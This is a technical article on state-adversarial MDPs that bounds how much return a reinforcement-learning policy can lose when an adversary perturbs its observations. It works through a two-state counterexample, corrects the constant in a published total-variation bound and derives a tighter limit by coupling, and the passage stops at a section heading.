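# How much return a policy can lose when its observations are attacked: total-variation bounds in state-adversarial MDPs

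## Attacks on observations and the state-adversarial MDP

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the program receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy, which is the rule for picking actions, to maximize the total reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning for game players, robot controllers and driving systems. These all depend on correct observations, so an attacker who can alter the sensor readings can steer the actions without tampering with the policy or its environment. Since 2020, researchers have mostly used a model called the state-adversarial Markov decision process to study how much reward such an attacker can destroy over a whole run.

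GPS spoofing is an everyday example of an attack on observations. An attacker transmits fake satellite signals, and the vehicle's receiver computes a false position from them. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south and disoriented the crew. The salvage took more than five weeks. The spoofing changed only the ship's displayed position, and the harm came from what the crew did, or failed to do, in response.

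Neural-network policies are easy to mislead in the same way. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained policies on four Atari games with three learning algorithms. After training, they added a small perturbation to the screen images before the policy received them. In many cases, a change of at most 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Saving the image in the ordinary 8-bit format would erase a change that small. Worse attacks were possible, because they computed each perturbation only to make the policy's preferred action less likely at that moment, without planning for the rest of the game.

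Robot policies are much larger now but still fragile. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Their success rates fell from 79–97% in clean conditions to 40–63% under a mix of disturbances, including delayed and dropped actions as well as changes to what the robot sees. The disturbances were not chosen to do the most harm, so these figures don't measure worst-case performance.

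### States, actions and value

The usual model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s,a,s′) for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives a probability distribution π(·|s) over the actions in each state s.

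Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now carries the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy at a state is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects from there on average:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

A reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. If R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step, every value lies between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ), for any policy and any attack on it.

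### An adversary that changes only what the agent sees

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model and named the result the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. At each step, the environment is in the true state s, and the adversary shows the agent a false observation ŝ = ν(s). The agent draws its action from π(·|ŝ). The reward and next state then depend on the true s and the action. The adversary can therefore do harm only by changing the agent's action.

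The problem would be trivial if the adversary could show any observation, so the model restricts it to a perturbation set B(s), the false observations it may show when the true state is s. For sensor readings, B(s) is usually a small ball around s, such as all readings that differ from s by at most ε in each coordinate. The limit applies to each step separately, so the adversary can use the full ε at every step of the episode.

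The clean policy acts on true states and has the value V_π(s). The attacked policy is the same policy acting on the adversary's observations, with π(·|ν(s)) in place of π(·|s). Write Ṽ_π(s) for its value under the strongest adversary, the one that pushes the value as low as B allows. The value gap at s is the difference:

$$\text{gap}(s) = V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)$$

As long as B(s) contains s itself, the adversary has the option of showing the truth, and the gap cannot be negative.

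The state-adversarial MDP resembles several older models but differs from each. A partially observable MDP also hides the true state, but its observation errors follow fixed probabilities and are not chosen in response to the policy. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and the adversary picks the transition probabilities, which suits uncertainty about a robot's mass or floor friction. In a two-player Markov game, both players see the true state and the opponent's moves change it directly. "Robust reinforcement learning" can refer to any of these models, and results for one do not automatically apply to another.

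### How far a false observation moves the policy

To measure the adversary's influence at a single state one needs a distance between two distributions over actions. The total-variation (TV) distance is half the summed absolute difference:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

Suppose that in the true state a driving policy steers left with probability 0.7, goes straight with probability 0.2 and steers right with probability 0.1, and that a false observation changes these probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the TV distance is half their sum, or 0.2. We halve the sum because it counts each shift in probability twice, once for the action that becomes less likely and once for the action that becomes more likely. The distance then ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no action.

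Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, equivalently define the same quantity as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. In the example, that set contains only "left", whose probability drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The TV distance is also the probability that draws from the two distributions disagree when they are paired to agree as often as possible, which is useful for counting losses. We can therefore picture the false observation in the example as changing the steering 20% of the time and leaving it unchanged otherwise.

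The per-state divergence D(s) is the largest such distance that the adversary can produce at s:

$$D(s) = \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

The maximum of D(s) over all states is the worst-state divergence δ. For a deterministic policy, D(s) is 0 if no allowed observation changes the action and 1 if at least one does. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) still build their training methods on the definition in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

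D(s) measures how much the action changes but not how much return the change loses, because it doesn't include the rewards or anything that happens afterwards.

### Finding the strongest adversary

The strongest adversary may have to plan, because a false observation that reduces the return only slightly now can lead the agent to a state where the next one reduces it much more. Zhang and colleagues proved that when the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP rather than a two-player game.

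The construction folds the policy into the environment. The adversary's states are the true states, and its actions at s are the observations in B(s). Once it has chosen ŝ, the fixed policy and the environment together determine the chances of what comes next:

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\, p(s'|s,a)$$

These probabilities depend only on the current state and the adversary's choice, which is what the Markov property requires. The adversary's reward is minus the agent's reward. (In the formal version the adversary may name any state as its observation, and a heavy penalty keeps it inside B(s).)

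By standard theory, any finite discounted MDP has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. If the policy under attack has no memory, an adversary that randomises or remembers the whole episode therefore does no better than one that uses the best fixed mapping from states to observations. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu et al., 2023) extends the construction to adversaries who can also tamper with states, actions and rewards, and shows that computing the optimal attack takes time polynomial in the size of the problem.

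The attacked value satisfies a Bellman equation, that is, an equation tying the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(s')\big]$$

If we remove the minimum and replace ŝ with s, this becomes the standard equation for the value of a policy. The false observation ŝ appears only inside π, while the transition probabilities and the reward depend on the true state s.

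One can solve the equation by starting from any guess for the values, computing the right-hand side at every state, and repeating with the results as the new guess. If two guesses differ by at most c at every state, then for any fixed ŝ the two right-hand sides differ by at most γc, because averaging over actions and next states cannot enlarge a difference and the discount multiplies it by γ. Taking the minimum over ŝ cannot enlarge it either, because two minima never differ by more than the largest difference between the quantities being minimised. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by at most γ, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem the equation has exactly one solution and the iteration converges to it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, 459 rounds are enough to reduce any initial error a hundredfold.

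When the states and allowed observations can be listed and the transition probabilities are known, one can compute V_π and Ṽ_π to any precision and subtract, so no bound is needed. Zhang and colleagues did this for a toy problem with three states, two actions and γ = 0.99, in which the adversary may show any state in place of any other. The policy that is optimal without an attack gets a reward of 1 at every step, so its clean value is 100 in every state. Under attack its value is 0 in every state, because the adversary can always show a state for which the policy takes the wrong action. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state has a clean value of only 50, but the attack doesn't lower this value because the policy ignores its observations.

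The toy problem has no neural network, so the weakness comes from the policy itself. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a small grid world. The agent reaches its target when its observations are not attacked, but an adversary that can shift its observed position by one cell repeatedly drives it into a trap.

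Choosing a good policy when the adversary will respond to it is much harder than evaluating a given policy. In the three-state problem, no single policy is best at every state, and McMahan and colleagues showed that finding the best defence is NP-hard in general when the adversary can alter observations. Computing the value gap of a fixed policy avoids that difficulty, but the exact calculation is infeasible for a policy that reads camera images, because there are far too many states to list.

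### A two-state example

Readers can check each later claim by hand on a smaller problem with a good state G and a trap state T. In G, the action "stay" gives a reward of +1 and keeps the agent in G, while "leave" gives −1 and moves the agent to T. In T, both actions give −1 and keep the agent in T forever. R_max is 1.

The policy always stays when it observes G. When it observes T, it leaves with probability δ and stays with probability 1−δ. The adversary may show T when the true state is G, so B(G) = {G, T}, but when the true state is T it can only show T. The action distributions for observations G and T are (1, 0) and (1−δ, δ), and their TV distance is ½(δ + δ) = δ. Hence D(G) = δ and D(T) = 0, so the worst-state divergence is δ.

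On true observations the agent never leaves G and earns 1 at every step, so V_π(G) = 1/(1−γ). In T it loses 1 at every step, so V_π(T) = −1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 these values are +10 and −10, the highest and lowest possible. The clean policy is optimal. It sometimes chooses "leave" when it sees T, but testing on true observations would never show a loss from this, because the choice makes no difference in T.

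Under attack the value of T is the same as before, Ṽ_π(T) = −1/(1−γ). In G the adversary compares showing the truth with showing T:

$$\tilde V_\pi(G) = \min\Big\{\,1 + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(G),\;\; (1-\delta)\big[1 + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(G)\big] + \delta\big[-1 + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(T)\big]\Big\}$$

The last bracket equals −1/(1−γ), the lowest value there is, so for any δ above 0 the adversary does best to show T at every step that the agent spends in G. The recursion becomes

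$$\tilde V_\pi(G) = (1-\delta)\big[1 + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(G)\big] - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The unknown value appears on both sides of the equation because an agent that gets through one step faces the same false observation at the next. The loss also outlasts the attack, because if the adversary stops after the agent has moved to T, the agent is still in T. Real systems may recover better than this. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) examines how far vision-language-action robot policies recover after an adversarial image patch is removed.

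This example is small enough to solve for the gap exactly. For a large neural network, one may be able to establish only an upper bound on D(s), by analysing how much the action distribution can change within each B(s). That bound applies to one decision at a time and does not identify the states where a bad action would lose much of the return. The problem is then to determine how much of the total return an adversary can remove if it can shift the action probabilities by at most δ at any state.

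## The total-variation bound and its proof

Zhang and colleagues answered this question with an upper limit on the value gap, which is Theorem 5 of their paper. For any policy π and the strongest adversary that B allows,

$$\max_s \big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big\} \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

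The double maximum on the right is the worst-state divergence δ, so the value gap is at most αδ. The constant α depends only on the discount factor and the size of the rewards. One can use the inequality without knowing the transition probabilities or the strongest adversary, which makes it attractive for neural-network policies.

The inequality has the right form, but α is slightly too small and should be 2R_max/(1−γ)². Working through the proof carefully gives this value and shows where the 2020 proof went wrong.

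### A bound for any two policies

The proof starts from a theorem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) that bounds how much the return can differ between any two policies π and π′ in the same MDP. Achiam and colleagues developed it for training. They wanted to improve a policy in small steps without breaking safety constraints, so they needed to know how much a small change in the policy could change the return.

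The theorem uses the discounted visitation distribution, which measures how often a policy visits each state and gives later visits less weight:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi, s_0)$$

The factor 1−γ makes the weights of all the states add up to 1. If r_π(s) is the average one-step reward that π earns in state s, the value of the policy from the starting state s₀ is

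$$V_\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s)$$

The division by 1−γ turns an average reward per step back into a total.

The theorem also contains a function f of the state, which one may choose freely. It replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) with R(s,a,s′) + γf(s′) − f(s). This lowers the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, f(s₀), so the difference between two policies stays the same. The choice of f does affect how tight the bound is. If f is the value function of π′, the bound becomes an exact equality, as Achiam and colleagues point out, but one would then have to know the attacked values in advance. Zhang and colleagues set f to zero, which leaves the rewards unchanged. The theorem then becomes

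$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_{\pi'}(s_0) \le \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^\pi(s)\big[r_\pi(s) - r_{\pi'}(s)\big]}_{\text{reward term}} + \underbrace{\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max_s |r_{\pi'}(s)| \sum_s d^\pi(s)\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi'(\cdot|s)\big)}_{\text{visitation term}}$$

(Achiam and colleagues write the reward term with the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s), which has no value when π never takes action a. The difference of average rewards avoids this problem. The two-state example needs that form, because the clean policy never leaves G.)

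To see what the two terms measure, imagine an agent that visits states as often as π does but earns the rewards of π′ in them. Adding and subtracting its return splits the difference in value exactly:

$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_{\pi'}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^\pi(s)\big[r_\pi(s) - r_{\pi'}(s)\big] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s \big[d^\pi(s) - d^{\pi'}(s)\big]\, r_{\pi'}(s)$$

The reward term measures the reward that the changed actions lose immediately, in the states that π visits anyway. The other sum measures the reward lost by ending up in different states. If a driver brakes late, the hard stop lowers the reward immediately, and the car's new position on the road may lower later rewards.

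The visitation term is an upper limit on this second cost. The cost is at most max|r_π′|/(1−γ) times the total difference in visits, Δ = Σ|d^π(s) − d^π′(s)|, so we need a limit on Δ. The visits at one step can differ for two reasons. They may have differed one step earlier, and moving on to the next state cannot enlarge that difference. Or the two policies may have chosen different actions in the same state, which adds at most twice the TV distance between them. If D̄ is the average TV distance over the states that π visits, and each step brings one factor of γ, then

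$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + 2\gamma \bar D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D$$

Achiam and colleagues proved this limit with matrices. If we multiply it by max|r_π′|/(1−γ), we get the visitation term.

### From two policies to an attack

For an attack, π is the clean policy and π′ is the attacked policy:

$$\pi'(\cdot|s) = \pi(\cdot|\nu^*(s))$$

Here ν* is the strongest adversary. The attacked policy is an ordinary policy in the original MDP, because the adversary affects the environment only through the agent's actions. Its value in that MDP is therefore Ṽ_π. At every state, the TV distance between the attacked policy and π is at most D(s), which is at most δ.

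In the reward term, the difference in average reward at a single state is

$$r_\pi(s) - r_{\pi'}(s) = \sum_a \big[\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)\big] \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, R(s,a,s') \le R_{\max} \sum_a |\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)| \le 2 R_{\max}\, \delta$$

The factor of 2 appears because the TV distance is half the summed absolute difference. The weights d^π(s) add up to 1, so the average over states is also at most 2R_max δ. Dividing by 1−γ bounds the reward term by 2R_max δ/(1−γ).

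In the visitation term, the average reward of the attacked policy is at most R_max in absolute value and the average TV distance is at most δ. The term is therefore at most 2γR_max δ/(1−γ)². The sum of the two limits is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big[(1-\gamma) + \gamma\big] = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta$$

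The starting state was arbitrary, so this bound holds for the largest gap over all states. Andam and colleagues stop the proof one step earlier and keep the average of D(s) over visited states in place of δ.

Some authors define TV distance without the factor of 1/2, which doubles every distance, so it helps to check which definition was used before putting numbers into the formula. Zhang and colleagues include the factor in the proof of Theorem 5 but omit it in their lemma on Gaussian policies, so that lemma gives distances twice as large as the theorem requires.

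### The missing factor

Equation 22 in the appendix of the 2020 paper is the two-policy bound with f = 0, but it is missing the factor 1/(1−γ) in front of the reward term. The later steps follow correctly from this equation, so the reward term contributes 2R_max δ instead of 2R_max δ/(1−γ), and the total is the published bound, 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]R_max δ.

Removing the factor 1−γ from the paper's definition of d^π would not repair the proof. The weights would then add up to 1/(1−γ), and the reward term in equation 22 would be correct as printed, but the next step of the proof relies on weights that add up to 1.

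Andam and colleagues reported the error in September 2026 and gave the corrected constant, 2R_max/(1−γ)². They call the error minor, and for the discount factors that people usually choose the numerical difference is small. The ratio of the published to the corrected constant is

$$\frac{1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2}{1/(1-\gamma)^2} = (1-\gamma)^2 + \gamma = 1 - \gamma + \gamma^2$$

This ratio is lowest at γ = 0.5, where it is 0.75, and rises to about 0.99 at γ = 0.99.

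Even so, the theorem is false with the published constant, and the two-state example is a counterexample that readers can check by hand. Take γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, with R_max = 1. The clean value of G is 1/(1−0.5) = 2, and the value of T is −2. Under attack, the agent stays in G with probability 0.99 and leaves with probability 0.01, so

$$\tilde V_\pi(G) = 0.99\,\big[1 + 0.5\,\tilde V_\pi(G)\big] + 0.01\,\big[-1 + 0.5 \times (-2)\big] = 0.97 + 0.495\,\tilde V_\pi(G)$$

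This gives Ṽ_π(G) = 0.97/0.505 ≈ 1.9208, and the true gap is about 0.0792. The two bounds are

$$\text{published: } 2\left[1 + \frac{0.5}{0.25}\right] \times 0.01 = 0.06, \qquad \text{corrected: } \frac{2}{0.25} \times 0.01 = 0.08$$

The published bound is smaller than the loss it should limit. The corrected bound is just above it.

The published proof undercounts the reward term of the gap. At each step in G, the attacked policy earns 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on average, 0.02 less than the clean policy. The clean policy is always in G, so the reward term is 0.02/(1−0.5) = 0.04. The remaining 0.0392 of the gap comes from time spent in T. The published proof bounds the reward term by 0.02 because it counts the loss only once, but the agent loses 0.02 at every step and the effective horizon is two steps.

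The choice of γ = 0.5 makes the failure easy to see, but the published bound fails for other discount factors too. Solving the same equation for general γ and δ gives

$$\text{gap}(G) = \frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}$$

This exceeds the published bound whenever δ is positive and less than (1−γ)²/(1−γ+γ²). The table shows both constants for R_max = 1.

| γ | Published constant | Corrected constant | Ratio | Published bound fails in the example for δ below |
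|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 182 | 200 | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 20,000 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

At γ = 0.99 the failure occurs only at tiny divergences and is at most 1% of the corrected bound. The formula also shows that the corrected constant is the smallest possible without extra assumptions, because the gap approaches 2δ/(1−γ)² as δ shrinks.

None of the four reviews that NeurIPS published for the paper by Zhang and colleagues mentions the missing factor. One reviewer could not follow the derivation of Theorem 5, and another said they had not read the appendix proofs very thoroughly. A third asked whether γ/(1−γ) could replace γ/(1−γ)² in the constant. It cannot, because in the two-state example with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound would then be 0.04, about half the true gap.

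Other papers on observation attacks placed the factor correctly years before the correction. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound with 1/(1−γ) on one term and 2γ/(1−γ)² on the other. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) keeps the factor when it applies a corollary of the Achiam theorem to safety costs instead of rewards.

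*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) still carries over the wrong constant. Its appendix includes the factor 1/(1−γ) when it quotes the two-policy bound, but the theorem this bound supports has the constant √2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]R_max. That constant is the published α adapted to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, and it does not follow from the equation in the appendix. The two-state example does not refute this version, because the Kullback–Leibler form is much looser there and gives a bound of about 0.43.

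Pedley and colleagues use the published α in bounds that they describe as certified robustness. Their main theorem states that pruning a network (setting some of its weights to zero) cannot make the bound larger. That conclusion still holds, because the same constant multiplies the bound before and after pruning. The bounds themselves are too small. Dividing them by 1−γ+γ² corrects them, which raises them by about 1% at γ = 0.99.

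### What the proof assumes

The corrected bound depends on five premises. (Achiam and colleagues also assume finitely many states and actions for simplicity. In continuous problems integrals replace the sums.)

The rewards must be bounded. Suppose that leaving G gave a reward of −1,000 instead of −1, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 as before. For the same policy, the attacked value of G would fall to about −17.9 and the gap would rise from 0.08 to 19.9. Without a bound on rewards, even a tiny δ could allow an arbitrarily large loss.

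R_max also has to cover rewards that the clean policy never encounters. Andam and colleagues estimate it as the largest absolute reward in the trajectories that the current policy has collected. That estimate is reasonable for setting the strength of a training penalty, but a bound computed from it isn't guaranteed to hold. In the modified example, a clean run that starts in G contains only rewards of +1, so the estimate of R_max would be 1 and the bound would be 0.08, about 250 times smaller than the true gap.

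Sometimes one can reduce R_max at no cost. Adding the same constant to every reward changes the clean and attacked values equally, so the gap stays the same. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from each of them lowers R_max from 1 to 0.5 and halves the bound. (If episodes can end, the zero rewards after the end need the same shift.)

The policy must have no memory, because the proof compares π(·|s) with π(·|ŝ), which makes sense only if the current observation alone determines the action probabilities. Suppose an agent leaves G only after observing T twice in a row. Replacing a single observation in an otherwise true history never changes what it does in G, so testing one false observation at a time would give a divergence of 0. But an adversary that shows T at two successive steps makes the agent leave with certainty, and with γ = 0.5 its return falls from 2 to 0. Treating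 the whole remembered history as the state restores the theorem, but then B has to include every false history that the adversary could build up, and δ may be much larger.

The theorem assumes that the adversary changes only the policy's observations, so the clean and attacked policies face the same transition probabilities and rewards. The proof uses this assumption to attribute the whole difference in value to the action probabilities. An adversary that could push the agent from G into T would cause a large loss even to a policy with δ = 0, for which the bound is 0. The theorem also does not cover the delayed and dropped actions in the LIBERO-MOR tests, because they change what the robot does after the policy has chosen an action.

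Zhang and colleagues assume a stationary adversary, one that always shows the same false observation in the same true state. The proof needs this assumption because the two-policy bound compares policies that depend only on the current state, and an adversary that changed its behavior over time would not produce such a policy. The final bound still covers every other adversary, including one limited to a few attacks, as long as each observation it shows lies in B(s). This is because no adversary can do more damage to a fixed policy without memory than the best stationary one. This argument fails if the policy has memory or keeps learning during the attack.

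Finally, the agent must draw its actions from the distributions that δ compares. Suppose a policy chooses left with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49, and a false observation swaps the two probabilities. The TV distance is 0.02. If the deployed policy instead always takes the more likely action, the same false observation changes the action every time, and the distance is 1. The problem is worse with continuous actions such as steering angles, because any change in a deterministic action, however small, gives a distance of 1. At that distance the bound is 2R_max/(1−γ)², which is more than the largest possible loss, 2R_max/(1−γ).

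This difference matters because researchers often train a stochastic policy and then test a deterministic one, as Andam and colleagues do in their experiments. A small δ for the stochastic policy does not guarantee a small δ for the deterministic one. Zhang and colleagues call the TV distance "malformed" for deterministic policies with continuous actions, and they analyse a version that adds random noise to each action.

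### A small gap can go with a low return

The theorem bounds the difference between the clean and attacked returns, but not how low both can be. In the two-state example, a policy that always leaves G, regardless of what it observes, has δ = 0, so its gap is 0 and the bound is exact. With γ = 0.5, its return from G is −2 with or without an attack, which is the lowest possible. The original policy with δ = 0.01 has a larger gap but still earns about 1.92 under the strongest attack, so choosing between the two by δ alone would select the worse policy.

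To learn anything about the attacked return itself, one must know the clean value and subtract the bound:

$$\tilde V_\pi(s) \ge V_\pi(s) - \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta$$

For the original policy this gives 2 − 0.08 = 1.92, slightly below the exact attacked value of 1.9208. The clean value of 2 is exact here, but for a neural network, engineers have to estimate it from test runs, and the theorem does not cover the sampling error in that estimate.

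## Why the horizon enters twice

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) appears squared in the corrected bound, 2R_max δ/(1−γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times longer and the bound a hundred times larger. The horizon enters once because every step gives the adversary another chance to change the action, and again because a single changed action can lower all the rewards that follow.

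Two variations of the two-state example separate these effects. In the first, the adversary can show a false observation only at the first step. The agent leaves G with probability δ, and if it leaves, it earns −1 instead of +1 at every step from then on, so the gap is 2δ/(1−γ). In the second, the adversary can attack at every step, but "leave" gives −1 for that step and keeps the agent in G. The agent loses 2δ per step on average, so the gap is again 2δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, both gaps are 0.2, compared with 18.2 in the original example, where the attack continues and the damage is permanent.

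### Running the two policies side by side

A technique called coupling makes this argument rigorous. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which presents a method for improving a policy in small, safe steps, uses coupling to compare a policy before and after an update. Coupling can also compare a clean policy with an attacked one.

We compare two copies of the environment that start in the same state, with the clean policy acting in one and the attacked policy in the other. We draw their actions jointly so that they match as often as possible, which makes the probability that they differ equal to the TV distance. In the earlier driving example, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.5 for left, 0.2 for straight and 0.1 for right. These sum to 0.8, so with probability 0.8 both policies take the same action, drawn in those proportions. Otherwise the clean policy steers left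 and the attacked policy goes straight or right with equal probability.

Each policy still takes each action just as often as it would alone, so the average difference between their returns is the value gap. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same pairing to compare policies in environments whose rules change over time.

Both copies of the environment also use the same random numbers, so as long as the actions match, they produce the same reward and move to the same next state. The runs therefore stay identical until the policies first choose different actions. From that step on, we assume the worst case, that the clean run earns R_max at every step and the attacked run earns −R_max.

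At each step that the runs reach together, they choose the same action with probability at least 1−δ. The probability that they are still together after t steps is then at least (1−δ)^t. The rewards at step t can differ only if the runs have separated by then, which has a probability of at most 1−(1−δ)^t, and they can differ by at most 2R_max. Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$\text{gap} \le 2R_{\max} \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big] = 2R_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}\right] = \frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}$$

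The last expression shows both roles of the horizon. A separation lowers the return by at most 2R_max/(1−γ), the discounted loss if the full reward range is lost at every step from then on. The runs reach a discounted number of 1/(1−γ+γδ) steps together, and at each of these steps they separate with probability δ. This number is smaller than 1/(1−γ) because it excludes steps after the first separation.

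The argument holds however the adversary chooses its false observations, as long as each one lies in B(s), which keeps the TV distance at that step to at most δ. The limit therefore applies directly to an adversary that changes its strategy during the episode, remembers everything that has happened or picks observations at random. The proof based on the two-policy theorem needed a separate argument to cover these adversaries. The policy itself must still have no memory.

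### The exact worst case

When R_max = 1, the new limit equals the gap in the two-state example for every discount factor γ and every δ. Multiplying the example's rewards by a constant extends this to any R_max. Any smaller limit that depends only on δ, γ and R_max would therefore be false for that example. Proving that a particular policy loses less requires more information about the policy or its environment.

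The limit also never exceeds 2R_max/(1−γ), the largest loss the reward range allows. It reaches that value only at δ = 1, when the adversary can force a different action immediately. The corrected bound 2R_max δ/(1−γ)² can exceed that maximum. It is a straight line in δ that touches the exact curve at δ = 0 and then rises above it.

The table compares the two for R_max = 1. Each cell gives the exact worst case, followed by the straight-line bound in brackets.

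| δ | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0200 (0.02) | 1.98 (2) | 182 (200) |
| 0.001 | 0.198 (0.2) | 18.2 (20) | 1,001 (2,000) |
| 0.01 | 1.83 (2) | 101 (200) | 1,820 (20,000) |
| 0.1 | 10.5 (20) | 183 (2,000) | 1,982 (200,000) |
| Largest possible loss | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

The two formulas nearly agree when δ is much smaller than 1−γ. In the top row, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the exact worst case by 99, close to the factor of 100 expected from a squared horizon. At δ = 0.1, the same change multiplies it by only 17. With a divergence this large, the runs usually separate within the first ten steps or so, so a longer episode adds few chances for a first mistake, but it still increases the reward left to lose. For δ much larger than 1−γ, the worst case is therefore close to 2R_max/(1−γ), which contains the horizon only once.

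The older proof gives too loose a bound because it overestimates how much the two state-visitation distributions can differ. Each distribution sums to 1, so their total difference cannot exceed 2. The proof bounds this difference by 2γδ/(1−γ), which is 19.8 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, almost ten times the maximum possible. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training game-playing agents, uses the same bound. Coupling gives 2γδ/(1−γ+γδ), which is 1.82 for the same values.

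### Episodes of fixed length

Many tasks stop after a fixed number of steps T and count every reward equally. The discounted formula is no use there, because 1/(1−γ) becomes infinite at γ = 1, but the coupling argument still works. One leaves out the discount and stops the sum at T:

$$\text{gap} \le 2R_{\max} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big] = 2R_{\max}\left[T - \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\big(1-(1-\delta)^T\big)\right]$$

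When δT is small, 1−(1−δ)^t is about δt, and the sum is approximately R_max δ T(T+1). Counting gives the same result. A wrong action at step 1 can spoil T rewards, a wrong action at step 2 can spoil T−1, and so on down to one reward at step T. That makes T(T+1)/2 pairs of a wrong action and a spoiled reward, and each pair adds at most 2R_max δ to the average loss.

For δ = 0.001 and R_max = 1, the limit is 0.11 for an episode of 10 steps, 9.8 for 100 steps and 737 for 1,000 steps. The largest possible losses are 20, 200 and 2,000, so the limit rises from about half a percent of the largest possible loss to 37%. A policy that looks safe in short test episodes may therefore lose much more in long ones, even if it responds to each observation in the same way. The two-state example attains this limit too, because after t steps under attack the agent has left G with probability exactly 1−(1−δ)^t.

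Published bounds do not always show the square explicitly, because one factor of the horizon can come from a sum over steps. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies robots that must keep the cost of every step low, for example to avoid collisions. Its bound on the difference between two policies sums the TV distance over all H+1 steps, numbered 0 to H, and multiplies the sum by 2(H+1). If the TV distance is the same at every step, that part of the bound grows with the square of the episode length.

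### A slightly wrong model of the environment

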